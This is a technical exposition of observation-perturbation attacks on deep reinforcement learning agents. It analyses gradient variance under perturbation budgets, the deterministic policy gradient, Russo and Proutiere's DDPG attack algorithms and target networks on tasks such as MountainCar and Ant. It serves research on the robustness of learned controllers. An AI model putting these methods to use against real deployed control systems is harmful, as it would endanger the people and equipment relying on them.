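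A Gaussian with independent components restricts which distributions the attacker can use. Correlations between components would require a full covariance matrix, as large as the matrix in NAF's quadratic critic. A Gaussian also has a single peak, whereas the harm in the steering example has two. This may make exploration less efficient, but it does not rule out an optimal attack, which can be deterministic. The mean only needs to settle on one of the peaks.

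### How the noise grows

The effect of dimension is easiest to calculate for a one-step attack whose payoff is exactly $g\cdot\delta$, where the attacker does not know the vector $g$. The attacker draws $\delta=\mu+\sigma z$, and $z$ has $n$ independent standard normal components. The payoff rises fastest if the mean moves in the direction of $g$. Suppose also that the attacker has an exact baseline, the expected payoff $g\cdot\mu$. Subtracting it from the payoff leaves $\sigma(g\cdot z)$, and the score is $z/\sigma$, so the estimate from one sample is

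$$\hat g = (g\cdot z)\,z.$$

Its mean is $g$, because $\mathbb{E}[z_iz_j]$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. To measure the noise, add up the variances of all $n$ components of $\hat g$, which gives the *total variance*. The distribution of $z$ looks the same from every direction, so one can rotate the axes until $g$ lies along the first. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat g\|^2=\|g\|^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[z_1^2(z_1^2+\dots+z_n^2)\big]=\|g\|^2\big(3+(n-1)\big)=(n+2)\|g\|^2.$$

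Subtracting the squared length of the mean leaves a total variance of $(n+1)\|g\|^2$. The variance grows with $n$ because the estimate multiplies all $n$ components of the draw by the same payoff, even though most of the draw lies in directions that did not affect the payoff.

Averaging $N$ samples divides the variance by $N$, so reducing it to $\|g\|^2$ takes about $n+1$ samples. The typical error is then as long as the gradient itself, and the estimate points roughly 45 degrees away from the true gradient. The last column of the table gives the number of samples needed to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the gradient's length.

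| Victim's observation | $n$ | Typical error of one sample | Samples for a variance of $\|g\|^2$ | Samples for an error of $0.1\,\|g\|$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | $2.2\,\|g\|$ | 5 | 500 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | $4.2\,\|g\|$ | 18 | 1,800 |
| Ant | 111 | $10.6\,\|g\|$ | 112 | 11,200 |
| One 84 × 84 image | 7,056 | $84\,\|g\|$ | 7,057 | 705,700 |

An attacker can update its policy with fewer samples than the table lists, because the errors of many small steps partly cancel. In practice it also rarely visits the same state twice, so it has to pool samples from different states through the shared network. The table therefore shows how the data requirement grows, not what batch size to use. The requirement grows in proportion to $n$, which is much slower than the exponential growth of a grid. This growth is a minor problem for attacks on simulated robots but a serious one for attacks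 on images.

A table of probabilities would make the gradient estimate far noisier than a Gaussian does. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) gives the variance of the score as $1-1/K$ for a uniform policy over $K$ discrete actions. This variance levels off at 1, but the gradient shrinks as the probability is spread over more actions. With an exact baseline, the variance of a one-sample estimate is $K-2$ times the squared length of the gradient. For the three-level grid on HalfCheetah, the attacker would need about $1.3\times10^8$ samples to reach the accuracy that a Gaussian reaches with 18.

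The example has so far assumed that nothing but the current perturbation affects the payoff. If other influences add independent noise with variance $\tau^2$, the estimate multiplies that noise by the score too, and the total variance becomes

$$(n+1)\|g\|^2+\frac{n\,\tau^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

In a long episode, some of this noise comes from the attacker's own later perturbations. Suppose each perturbation affects only the reward of its own step, always through the same $g$. At a discount factor of 0.99, the later perturbations then add about 49 times as much variance as the current one. On Ant, the attacker would need about 5,600 samples instead of 112 to reduce the variance of its gradient estimate to $\|g\|^2$.

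Most implementations of PPO and TRPO reduce this noise with *generalized advantage estimation*, which gives less weight to rewards far in the future and relies on a learned value function instead. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) notes that this biases the gradient wherever the value function is wrong. The method reduces the noise from a long horizon but does not remove the $(n+1)\|g\|^2$ term in the formula, which remains even with an exact baseline and a one-step episode.

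A small perturbation budget increases the second term because it forces the attacker to keep $\sigma$ small. Halving $\sigma$ quadruples the term. Silver and colleagues note that the variance of a Gaussian policy gradient is proportional to $1/\sigma^2$ and grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic. *Discretizing Continuous Action Space with Unimodal Probability Distributions for On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same point and analyses a one-step problem in which every action earns the same reward. A baseline would remove all the noise in that problem, but it cannot remove noise from random events that the state does not predict. When a tiny perturbation changes the victim's return only slightly, this noise can easily hide the effect.

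Fujita and Maeda found PPO more sensitive than TRPO to noisy gradients, and suggest that this is partly because PPO updated on minibatches of 64 actions while TRPO used 5,000. By the formula for the simplest case, the variance with 64 samples is $1.75\,\|g\|^2$ on Ant and $110\,\|g\|^2$ on an image. With 5,000 samples, it falls to $0.02\,\|g\|^2$ and $1.4\,\|g\|^2$.

### What a good critic would save

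The attacker can remove much of the noise if it can predict the effect of each component. Because the components of the Gaussian are independent, the baseline for one component can depend on the values drawn for all the others. In the example, an ideal baseline of this kind leaves only $g_i\delta_i$ in the payoff for component $i$. The estimate for that component becomes $g_iz_i^2$, and the total variance falls from $(n+1)\|g\|^2$ to $2\|g\|^2$, whatever the dimension.

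However, that baseline requires knowing $g$, which the attacker is trying to find. *Variance Reduction for Policy Gradient with Action-Dependent Factorized Baselines* tested learned baselines on a synthetic task in which an action with 12 to 2,000 components must match a target. With 100 components or more, training converged only about 10 per cent faster with the learned baselines than with an ordinary one.

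A deterministic actor avoids the sampling noise by moving its output along the critic's gradient with respect to the perturbation, which is $g$ in the example. This is exact only if the critic already has the right slope, and learning that slope also takes data. A linear payoff with an unknown constant has $n+1$ unknowns, so determining it takes $n+1$ trials even without noise. With the same number of trials, the score-function estimate still has an error as large as the gradient itself.

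With noise of variance $\tau^2$, fitting the critic by least squares to a large number $N$ of samples leaves an error of about $n\tau^2/(\sigma^2N)$, which equals the second term of the score-function variance after averaging over $N$ samples. The critic therefore removes the noise from the attacker's own draw, but not the noise from other sources.

The critic can also reuse old data. A regression can use perturbations drawn from any earlier policy, and in the linear example every past trial remains informative. The score-function gradient, by contrast, is an average over the current policy. PPO and TRPO can briefly reuse recent samples by reweighting them, but then discard them and collect new ones. An off-policy attacker can therefore spread the samples needed to learn $g$ over all its updates, although over a whole episode it has to keep correcting the critic as its own later behaviour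 changes.

Silver and colleagues compared the two approaches directly on a one-step problem with 10, 25 and 50 action components. The cost was quadratic,

$$-r(a)=(a-a^*)^\top C\,(a-a^*),$$

where every component of the target $a^*$ was 4 and the eigenvalues of $C$ were 0.1 or 1. The stochastic learner adapted the mean and variance of a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction. The deterministic learner adapted only its output and explored with Gaussian noise of fixed width. Both fitted a linear critic afresh to each batch, whose length was twice the number of components, and updated the actor once per batch. The deterministic learner thus paid for its knowledge of the slope within the experiment, and did not reuse earlier batches.

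The deterministic learner clearly outperformed the stochastic one, and its advantage grew with the number of components. With 50 components, Silver and colleagues reported an advantage of several orders of magnitude. They averaged five runs with the best settings for each method, and measured the cost of the mean action so that exploration did not count against either. Giving the stochastic learner the same fixed variance did not help it.

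The "orders of magnitude" describe the remaining cost, however, not the amount of data. If every update shrinks the cost by a constant factor, even a moderately faster learner soon reaches a cost orders of magnitude lower. The problem also had a single state and no noise, which made it easy to fit a critic. Silver and colleagues also tested three standard control tasks with low-dimensional actions, where the deterministic learner was only slightly ahead, averaged over 30 runs. These results support the calculation's prediction that the gap widens with dimension, but do not show how wide it would be for an attacker.

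### When samples fall outside the budget

A Gaussian can produce arbitrarily large values, so some draws exceed the attacker's budget. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, attackers usually clip each component to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. With a mean of zero and $\sigma=\varepsilon$, clipping alters about 32 per cent of the components, and on Ant practically every perturbation has at least one altered component. The learner can then compute the score from the perturbation it sampled or from the clipped one that the victim received, a distinction made by Eisenach, Yang and colleagues (2018) in *Marginal Policy Gradients*.

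Computing the score from the clipped perturbation biases the gradient, because clipped perturbations don't follow the Gaussian density and their scores no longer average to zero. For example, if the mean of one component is $+\varepsilon$ and $\sigma=\varepsilon$, the average score is $-0.39/\sigma$. Training without a baseline would then push the mean inwards even if every perturbation earned the same positive payoff, and outwards if that constant payoff were negative. A baseline reduces this error but does not eliminate it in general.

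Computing the score from the draw before clipping avoids this error. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that clipping is harmless here because it can be treated as part of the environment, so the attacker is solving an ordinary problem with unbounded actions. Fujita and Maeda agree that this estimate is unbiased, but show that it is noisier than necessary because draws with the same effect on the victim, such as $1.5\,\varepsilon$ and $3\,\varepsilon$, receive different scores. Their estimator gives all draws beyond a bound the same score, computed from the total probability of drawing a value beyond that bound, which lowers the variance without adding bias.

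In tests with 50 runs per setting, the new estimator significantly improved PPO's average performance during training on seven of ten simulated robot tasks, and TRPO's on fewer. On a humanoid robot trained for ten million steps, it raised this average by 17 per cent with PPO and 22 per cent with TRPO.

Clipping is still often described as a source of bias, even when the scores come from the original draws. In *Improving Stochastic Policy Gradients in Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chou, Maturana and Scherer (2017) argue that bounded actions bias Gaussian policies, and propose the Beta distribution, which only produces values within its bounds. They report faster learning and higher task scores with it. Eisenach and colleagues say that whether clipping biases the gradient depends on how the learner models the Q-function. For instance, a critic that takes the original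 draw as input may wrongly predict that $3\,\varepsilon$ does more harm than $1.5\,\varepsilon$.

*Truncated Gaussian Policy for Debiased Continuous Control* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a different kind of bias, in the actions the policy tries rather than in the gradient estimate. Clipping concentrates probability at the bounds, so the learner gathers much of its experience there, and the mean can drift further out. In a standard PPO run on HalfCheetah, where the bounds are ±1, the largest means reached 3 to 5 in absolute value. If an attacker's mean for one component reaches $3\,\varepsilon$ with $\sigma=\varepsilon$, only 2.3 per cent of its draws fall inside the budget. In the linear example, the true gradient for that component shrinks to 2.3 per cent of $g_i$, so the attacker would be slow to move away from the bound if it turned out to be a bad choice. *SOMA* (2026), on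 a four-legged robot that moves stacked objects, still cites weak gradients near the bounds as a reason to replace the Gaussian with a Beta distribution.

This pull towards the bounds may hurt an attacker less than it hurts a robot controller, because the most harmful perturbation under an $\ell_\infty$ budget is often at a corner of the cube. Fujita and Maeda note that a clipped Gaussian can easily learn to choose extreme values by moving its mean outwards, whereas a Beta distribution has to become almost deterministic. Lee and colleagues similarly found that a Gaussian truncated at the bounds used extreme actions too rarely, and that it worked better once they narrowed its spread near the bounds.

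An $\ell_2$ budget restricts the spread much more. A Gaussian draw around zero typically has length $\sigma\sqrt n$, so the attacker needs a $\sigma$ of about $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$ to stay within the ball, which is $0.095\,\varepsilon$ on Ant and $0.012\,\varepsilon$ on an image. The noise term $n\tau^2/\sigma^2$ then grows with the square of $n$. If the attacker keeps $\sigma=\varepsilon$ instead, nearly every draw lands outside the ball, and scaling it back to the surface preserves only its direction.

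Eisenach and colleagues derive an estimator for actions that are directions. It ignores the length of the sampled vector, which does not affect the action. They report substantial improvements in a battle game and a navigation task. For a linear payoff and a mean of zero, ignoring the length removes about 35 per cent of the variance in two dimensions but less than half a per cent in 111, where the length is only one of 111 varying quantities.

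## A deterministic actor guided by a critic

A *deterministic actor* outputs one perturbation for each state and improves it by following the slope of a learned critic, which avoids the sampling noise of the score-function gradient. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) is the standard algorithm of this kind, and Russo and Proutiere use it to train most of their attackers.

### The deterministic policy gradient

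Policy iteration would have the attacker find the perturbation with the highest Q-value in every state. Silver and colleagues replace that search with a small step in the direction in which the Q-value rises fastest. Let $\phi$ be the weights of the actor $\chi_\phi$, which maps a true state $s$ to a false state $\bar s$, and let $J(\phi)$ be the attacker's expected return. In the notation of the attack MDP, their *deterministic policy gradient theorem* states that

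$$\nabla_\phi J=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho^\chi}\Big[\nabla_\phi\chi_\phi(s)\;\nabla_{\bar s}Q^\chi(s,\bar s)\big|_{\bar s=\chi_\phi(s)}\Big].$$

Here $\rho^\chi$ weights each state by how often the attacker visits it, and a visit after $t$ steps counts $\gamma^t$.

The two factors come from the chain rule. The first gives the effect of each weight on each component of the false state, and the second is a list of the Q-value's $n$ slopes, one for each component. Suppose that raising one weight by a small amount $h$ raises the MountainCar's reported position by $2h$ and lowers its reported velocity by $h$. If the Q-value rises by 3 per unit of reported position and by 5 per unit of reported velocity, it changes by $2h\cdot3-h\cdot5=h$, so the attacker should raise the weight.

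As in the stochastic case, the formula contains no term for the effect of the weights on later perturbations and states. Differentiating $V^\chi(s)=Q^\chi(s,\chi_\phi(s))$ shows why:

$$\nabla_\phi V^\chi(s)=\nabla_\phi\chi_\phi(s)\,\nabla_{\bar s}Q^\chi(s,\bar s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\nabla_\phi V^\chi(s')\big].$$

The last term is the same quantity one step later, and it covers everything that happens from then on. Substituting the equation into itself repeatedly leaves only the first term, summed over all the states visited. According to Silver and colleagues, researchers believed before this result that such a gradient did not exist or that computing it required a model of the environment.

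Silver and colleagues also proved that, for a wide class of policies, the stochastic policy gradient approaches the deterministic one as the policy's spread $\sigma$ shrinks to zero. The deterministic formula gives that limit without sampling perturbations. They tested the method on a simulated octopus arm with 50 state variables and 20 muscle and rotation controls. Earlier work had simplified these controls to six preset patterns of muscle activity. All ten training runs reached a good solution.

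### What has to be smooth

The proof assumes that a small change in the action has a small effect on what follows. In their supplement, Silver and colleagues require the reward and the probability density of the next state to be continuous and have continuous derivatives with respect to the action. The policy must also vary smoothly with its weights. In the attack MDP, the action is the false state, so the victim's policy has to be smooth too. A victim that outputs continuous actions from a neural network nearly meets this condition. The common ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, have kinks, but a perturbation rarely lands exactly on one.

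Many simulators violate the conditions in another way. The current state and action determine the next state exactly, so there is no density to differentiate. *Deterministic Policy Gradients With General State Transitions* (Cai, Pan and Tang, 2018) lists MountainCar among the affected tasks and gives an example in which the gradient can be infinite. The state has two components, and at each step both become twice their sum, plus the action. If both components start higher by the same small amount, the difference quadruples at every step, while discounting multiplies its weight by only $\gamma$. The slope of the value is therefore finite only for $\gamma<1/4$.

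Cai and colleagues prove that the gradient exists under deterministic transitions if $\gamma<1/(nc)$, where $n$ is the number of state components and $c$ bounds how much any component of the next state changes per unit change in a component of the current one. MountainCar has two state components, position and velocity, and the next position is roughly the current position plus the velocity. This makes $c$ about 1, so the guarantee covers only discount factors below about a half. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and they also prove that the gradient exists for every discount factor if small disturbances do not grow along the trajectory, which they define using the eigenvalues of the transition's derivatives. DDPG has learned good policies on many simulated robots with deterministic physics, so it can work even when the conditions of the original theorem do not hold.

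When the victim samples from a finite set of actions, the attacker's problem is smoother than the environment. The false state changes only the probabilities $\pi(a|\bar s)$, so the Q-value has a gradient with respect to the false state wherever those probabilities do, even if each action leads to a single next state.

### Algorithm 1, step by step

Russo and Proutiere give two versions of their training procedure. Algorithm 1, for the black-box attacker, runs as follows, where $w$ denotes the critic's weights.

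1. Create an actor $\chi_\phi$, a critic $Q_w$, a slowly changing copy of each (with weights $\phi^-$ and $w^-$), and an empty store of past steps.
2. Observe the true state $s$. Add random noise to the actor's raw output, project the sum onto the norm ball, and add the resulting perturbation to $s$ to get $\bar s$.
3. Show $\bar s$ to the victim and let it act. Observe the attacker's reward $\bar r$ and the next state $s'$.
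4. Store $(s,\bar s,\bar r,s')$.
5. At regular intervals, draw a random batch of $N$ stored steps.
6. For each step $i$ in the batch, compute a target for the critic,
$$y_i=\bar r_i+\gamma\,Q_{w^-}\big(s'_i,\chi_{\phi^-}(s'_i)\big).$$
7. Adjust $w$ to reduce the average of $\big(y_i-Q_w(s_i,\bar s_i)\big)^2$.
8. Adjust $\phi$ in the direction
$$\frac1N\sum_i\nabla_\phi\chi_\phi(s_i)\,\nabla_{\bar s}Q_w(s_i,\bar s)\big|_{\bar s=\chi_\phi(s_i)}.$$
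9. Move the two copies slightly towards the trained networks, and return to step 2.

In MountainCar the victim loses a point per step, so an attacker trained to lower the victim's return receives a reward of $\bar r=+1$ per step. If the copied critic's estimate for the next state is 60, the target is $1+0.99\cdot60=60.4$. If the critic's current estimate for this perturbation is 58, the update raises it toward 60.4.

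The target resembles DQN's, except that the actor's output replaces the maximum over all perturbations. Computing it takes one pass through each copied network, whether the perturbation has two components or 7,056. Step 8 then improves the actor based on how the Q-value changes around the perturbation that the actor would choose now. This step does not use the stored $\bar s_i$, because an older actor may have produced it.

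Step 7 fits the critic's values, but step 8 uses its slopes, which can be wrong even when the values are accurate. For example, suppose the true Q-value rises by 0.5 as the shift $\delta$ in one reading goes from −0.05 to +0.05, which is a slope of 5. If the critic's error is $0.02\sin(500\,\delta)$, its values are off by at most 0.02, but its slope is off by up to 10, enough to make the slope negative and move the actor in the wrong direction. Silver and colleagues warn that an approximate critic may not give a direction of improvement. They describe a class of *compatible* critics that preserve the true gradient, but these critics have to match the slope of the Q-function, and unbiased samples of that slope are hard to obtain.

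In practice, Silver and colleagues fit the critic to values and rely on it being smooth, and DDPG does the same. In *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), Balduzzi and Ghifary train the critic to learn both the value and its gradient. Lillicrap and colleagues note that Balduzzi and Ghifary tested this method on only two low-dimensional problems.

### The replay buffer

The store of past steps is called the *replay buffer*, which Lillicrap and colleagues adopted from DQN. Most methods for training neural networks assume that the examples are independent, but successive states in an episode are nearly identical. Drawing old steps at random breaks up these runs of similar examples. The buffer has a fixed size, and once it is full, new steps replace the oldest ones.

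The attacker can still learn from old steps because how the victim and the environment respond to $\bar s$ in state $s$ does not depend on the attacker's current policy. Only the target in step 6 depends on that policy, and the attacker recomputes the target at every update.

A stochastic off-policy method usually has to reweight old actions by how likely the current policy is to choose them. The deterministic gradient doesn't need these weights because it contains no average over actions. Under the settings Russo and Proutiere report, updating at every step would use each recorded step about 30 times on the continuous version of MountainCar and about 230 times on LunarLander.

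This reuse makes the actor's gradient approximate even if the critic is perfect. The theorem averages over the states the current actor visits, but the buffer contains states that earlier actors reached with exploration noise. Silver and colleagues therefore change the objective to the current policy's value averaged over the states in the data. The exact gradient of this objective has an extra term, because changing the actor's weights also changes later perturbations and hence $Q^\chi$. They drop this term, arguing that doing so can preserve the local optima.

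### Replacing the perturbation with the victim's action

Algorithm 1's critic has to learn how the victim responds to false states as well as how the environment responds to the victim. An attacker that knows the victim's policy can separate the two. Start from the definition of the Q-value in the attack MDP:

$$Q^\chi(s,\bar s)=\bar r(s,\bar s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar P(s'|s,\bar s)\,V^\chi(s').$$

The attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's, and $V^\chi=-V^{\pi\circ\chi}$. Inserting both, together with the definitions of $\bar r$ and $\bar P$, gives

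$$Q^\chi(s,\bar s)=-\sum_a\pi(a|\bar s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^{\pi\circ\chi}(s')\Big].$$

The bracket is the victim's return if it takes action $a$ now and remains under attack afterwards, which is $Q^{\pi\circ\chi}(s,a)$. A deterministic victim takes only the action $\pi(\bar s)$, so the sum has a single term:

$$Q^\chi(s,\bar s)=-\,Q^{\pi\circ\chi}\big(s,\pi(\bar s)\big).$$

Russo and Proutiere's printed derivation begins with $-\bar r$. The sign should be positive by their definition of $\bar r$, though the result is correct.

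The identity means that two perturbations that cause the same action in the same state have the same value to the attacker. The critic can therefore take the victim's action as its input instead of the false state. On Ant, the true and false states together have $111+111=222$ components, while the true state and the victim's action have $111+8=119$. With the layer sizes that Russo and Proutiere use, this gives the critic about 19 per cent fewer weights.

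The greater saving is that the critic has less to learn. Suppose that, near a given state, the victim's action changes linearly with the perturbation, the attacker knows how, and the harm is linear in the action. The critic then has to estimate eight slopes instead of 111. In the least-squares calculation from the previous section, outside noise of variance $\tau^2$ left a total squared error of about $111\,\tau^2/(\sigma^2N)$ in the gradient with respect to the perturbation. When the critic takes the victim's action as input, that error is about $8\,\tau^2/(\sigma^2N)$, nearly 14 times smaller, provided that perturbations can move the eight motor commands independently.

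A critic of this kind can also learn from records of a different agent on the same task, because its training requires data on what the environment did after action $a$, but not on why the victim took it. An attacker that has the victim's own critic could even initialize the new critic from it, since $\pi\circ\chi$ equals $\pi$ before the attack begins.

### Algorithm 2 and what it needs to know

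Algorithm 2 puts the identity to use. It stores $(s,a,\bar r,s')$, where $a=\pi(\bar s)$ is the action that the victim took, and it trains a critic $Q_w(s,a)$ to estimate the victim's return under attack. Written with the victim's reward $r=-\bar r$, the critic's target is

$$r+\gamma\,Q_{w^-}\big(s',\pi(\chi_{\phi^-}(s'))\big).$$

The attacker wants this return to be low, so the actor moves against the critic's slope. The chain rule now has three factors, which Russo and Proutiere write in this order:

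$$\nabla_\phi J=-\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\nabla_aQ_w(s,a)\;\nabla_{\bar s}\pi(\bar s)\;\nabla_\phi\chi_\phi(s)\big].$$

On Ant, the first factor contains eight slopes. The second is an $8\times111$ matrix that converts them into slopes for the components of the false state, and the third converts those into slopes for the actor's weights. The attacker computes all this by ordinary backpropagation through the victim's network, without changing the victim's weights.

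| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored step | $s,\ \bar s,\ \bar r,\ s'$ | $s,\ a,\ \bar r,\ s'$ |
| Critic's inputs on Ant | 222 | 119 |
| Slopes that the critic supplies on Ant | 111 | 8 |
| What the attacker must have | States and rewards | States, rewards, and the victim's actions and gradients |

Algorithm 2 requires a copy of the victim's network that the attacker can query with any input. The critic's target contains $\pi(\chi_{\phi^-}(s'))$, the action the victim would take if the current copy of the actor chose the false state. The victim may never have seen that false state, so watching it act would not be enough, even if the attacker could obtain the gradients at the observations the victim receives. The attacker could train an imitation of the victim on recorded pairs of $\bar s$ and $a$, but the accuracy of the gradients would then depend on how closely the imitation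 matched the victim.

If both critics were exact, the two algorithms would give the actor the same gradient. With fitted critics, Algorithm 2 has the advantage of calculating the victim's part of the gradient exactly. This becomes a drawback where the victim's output has saturated. Russo and Proutiere's continuous-control victims end in a tanh function, which keeps each output between −1 and 1. At an output of 0.99, the function's slope is only 2 per cent of its maximum, so Algorithm 2's actor receives almost no signal, even if a slightly larger perturbation would reverse the action. A critic that takes the false state as input might have learned about that reversal from other steps in the buffer. Russo and Proutiere's diagram of the networks shows this kind of critic, and they report no separate results for Algorithm 2.

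### When the victim's actions are discrete

The identity also reveals a difficulty in attacking victims trained with DQN. In MountainCar such a victim has only three actions, so $Q^\chi(s,\bar s)$ can take at most three values in any state, however many false states the attacker can choose from. Suppose the victim's return under attack would be −80 after pushing left, −76 after coasting and −70 after pushing right. The attacker's Q-value is then a piecewise constant function of the false state, with values 80, 76 and 70 and jumps where the victim switches actions. Its gradient is zero between jumps and undefined at them.

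With a perfect critic, step 8 would therefore leave the actor unchanged, although a better perturbation might be nearby. Consider a one-step task in which the true reading $s$ is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The correct move is right if $s$ is positive and left if it is negative, and the victim always follows this rule on the reading it receives. The attacker adds the same small shift $\delta>0$ to every reading and earns 1 if the victim moves the wrong way. This happens when $s$ lies between $-\delta$ and 0, which has probability $\delta/2$. The attacker's expected payoff therefore rises at a rate of $1/2$ as $\delta$ grows, but the deterministic policy gradient formula gives zero because almost every reading lies on a plateau. The theorem does not apply here because the payoff is not continuous in the false reading.

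The actor can learn only because the critic is imperfect. A neural network with ReLU units is a continuous function, so it replaces each cliff with a ramp. If the ramp in the example has width $b$ and is centred on the point where the victim's decision changes, its slope is $1/b$ and a fraction $b/2$ of all readings fall on it. As long as $\delta$ is at least $b/2$, the average slope is $1/2$, which is the correct answer.

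If the ramp is wider than that, it includes some positive readings, for which a larger shift makes the victim's correct move more secure. These readings push the actor toward a smaller shift. With $b=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the average slope is only 0.1 instead of 0.5.

A very narrow ramp gives an estimate that is right on average but noisy. Russo and Proutiere use batches of 164 readings for MountainCar. With $b=0.01$, such a batch has on average 0.8 readings on the ramp, and about 44 per cent of batches have none. The actor receives no signal from most states and a very strong one from a few, so a critic that fits the true Q-function more closely can be a worse guide in this respect.

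Real critics don't necessarily form such regular ramps, and their slopes on a plateau may be only fitting error. If no stored perturbation has made the victim switch actions in similar states, nothing in the data trains the critic to slope towards the switch, so the actor depends on exploration noise to find it.

The score-function gradient avoids this problem because it needs no derivative of the payoff, but in any one state it quickly vanishes as the policy's action distribution narrows. For a cliff of height 1 at a distance of 0.02 from the mean of a Gaussian policy, the slope of the expected payoff with respect to that mean is about 12 when $\sigma=0.02$ and about 0.03 when $\sigma=0.005$.

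Algorithm 2 fails completely against a victim that always picks its highest-valued discrete action. The zero slope now comes from the victim's own policy, $\nabla_{\bar s}\pi(\bar s)$, where no smoothing by the critic can remove it. The general form of the identity suggests a remedy. The attacker could train a critic with one output per action and replace the victim's choice with a softmax, which turns the victim's Q-values into smoothly varying probabilities. The slope with respect to the false state would then be

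$$-\sum_a\nabla_{\bar s}\pi(a|\bar s)\,Q^{\pi\circ\chi}(s,a).$$

This is exact if the victim randomises in that way. For a victim that does not, the attacker has to choose how sharply the probabilities favour the best action, with the same compromise as in choosing the width of the ramp.

Russo and Proutiere trained DDPG attackers against DQN victims on MountainCar and CartPole, and these attackers did more damage than the gradient attack. The difficulty evidently did not prevent training with perturbations of two and four components. In a larger space, random noise is less likely to hit the few directions that change the victim's action, so the critic may have fewer abrupt changes in value to smooth.

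### Network sizes and training settings

The actor in Russo and Proutiere's experiments has hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 ReLU units. Its output layer has one tanh unit for each component of the state, followed by the fixed projection onto the norm ball. The critic has hidden layers of the same sizes and a single output. On MountainCar each network has about 166,000 weights and biases. Russo and Proutiere did not try to optimise the architecture.

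The table lists their settings for each task alongside those of Lillicrap and colleagues, who used hidden layers of 400 and 300 units for ordinary control from low-dimensional observations.

| Task | Training steps | Buffer size | Batch size | Learning rate, actor | Learning rate, critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 40,000 | 15,000 | 164 | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | 60,000 | 30,000 | 32 | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
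| LunarLander | 50,000 | 15,000 | 256 | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ |
| CartPole | 40,000 | 15,000 | 92 | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-2}$ |
| Lillicrap and colleagues, ordinary control | up to 2,500,000 | 1,000,000 | 64 | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-3}$ |

The critic's learning rate is ten times the actor's throughout. The actor's gradient is useful only if the critic has kept up with the current policy. Silver and colleagues also require the critic to learn on a faster timescale than the actor in the version of their method that they expect to converge. Lillicrap and colleagues point out that convergence is no longer guaranteed with neural networks.

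The attackers used a discount factor of 0.99 and a warm-up of 3,000 to 5,000 steps, with each step covering four simulator frames. Russo and Proutiere ran everything on one desktop computer with a consumer graphics card, so the attack needs no unusual computing power, though it needs a lot of access to the victim. The attackers trained for as many steps as the victims on MountainCar, nearly twice as many on CartPole and LunarLander, and three times as many on continuous MountainCar (60,000 against 20,000). The largest perturbation in these four tasks, on LunarLander, has eight components, so an attacker that has to choose 111 or 7,056 may well need a longer run and a larger buffer.

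## Target networks and errors in the critic

A DDPG attacker records the effect of each perturbation over a single step, but its critic has to estimate the damage over the rest of the episode. The training target therefore uses the critic's own estimate for the next state to account for later steps. This *bootstrapping* lets the attacker learn from single steps instead of complete episodes, but it also carries the critic's errors into its training targets.

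### How an error feeds on itself

Small errors in the critic accumulate over time steps. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) shows that a critic that misses its target slightly at every step estimates the true return minus the discounted sum of these errors. At a discount factor of 0.99, missing by 0.1 in the same direction at every step produces a total error of 10. For comparison, an attacker that earned 1 per step forever would have a value of 100.

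An error can also grow without limit. Suppose a critic has a single weight $w$ and gives one state the value $w$ and the next state the value $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is zero. If the attacker trains only on the first state, the target is $0.99\cdot2w$, nearly twice the current estimate. Raising the estimate toward the target also raises the target, because both depend on $w$. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies $w$ by 1.098, so the error doubles about every seven updates.

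The episode ends after the second state, so training on that state as often as on the first would pull $w$ back to zero. The failure therefore requires bootstrapping, a network that shares weights between states, and training data that do not match the states the policy visits. An attacker that learns from a replay buffer meets all three conditions.

### Slow copies of the actor and critic

*Target networks* are the slowly changing copies of the actor and critic from which DDPG computes its targets. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of either network and $\theta^-$ for those of its copy, each update moves the copy by

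$$\theta^-\leftarrow(1-\tau)\,\theta^-+\tau\,\theta.$$

This is a *soft* update. DQN usually makes *hard* updates, which overwrite the whole copy at fixed intervals. Russo and Proutiere's DQN attacker on Pong overwrites its copy every 1,000 steps.

After $k$ soft updates, a fraction $(1-\tau)^k$ of the copy's old value remains. This fraction halves in about 693 updates at $\tau=0.001$ and about 69 at $\tau=0.01$. With a copy at $\tau=0.001$, the error in the one-weight example doubles about every 720 updates instead of every seven.

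The error still grows, however. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes the general point that target networks make the updates steadier but do not change where they end up. For a critic that is linear in its weights, the updates converge if the data come from the policy that the critic evaluates, but may not converge on other data. Target networks give a DDPG attacker time to correct an error with new data before it grows large.

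The copies also slow down learning. Even if the critic fitted its targets perfectly at once, each update would move its copy only a fraction $\tau$ of the way towards values that include rewards one step further ahead. The effect of a reward therefore spreads back by about one step every $1/\tau$ updates. The table applies this estimate to Russo and Proutiere's settings, assuming that their attackers updated at every step after the warm-up.

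| Task | $\tau$ | Updates until half the old value remains | Updates in the run | Steps that a reward travels back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 0.001 | 693 | 36,000 | 36 |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | 0.001 | 693 | 57,000 | 57 |
| LunarLander | 0.001 | 693 | 45,000 | 45 |
| CartPole | 0.01 | 69 | 36,000 | 360 |
| Lillicrap and colleagues, ordinary control | 0.001 | 693 | up to 2,500,000 | 2,500 |

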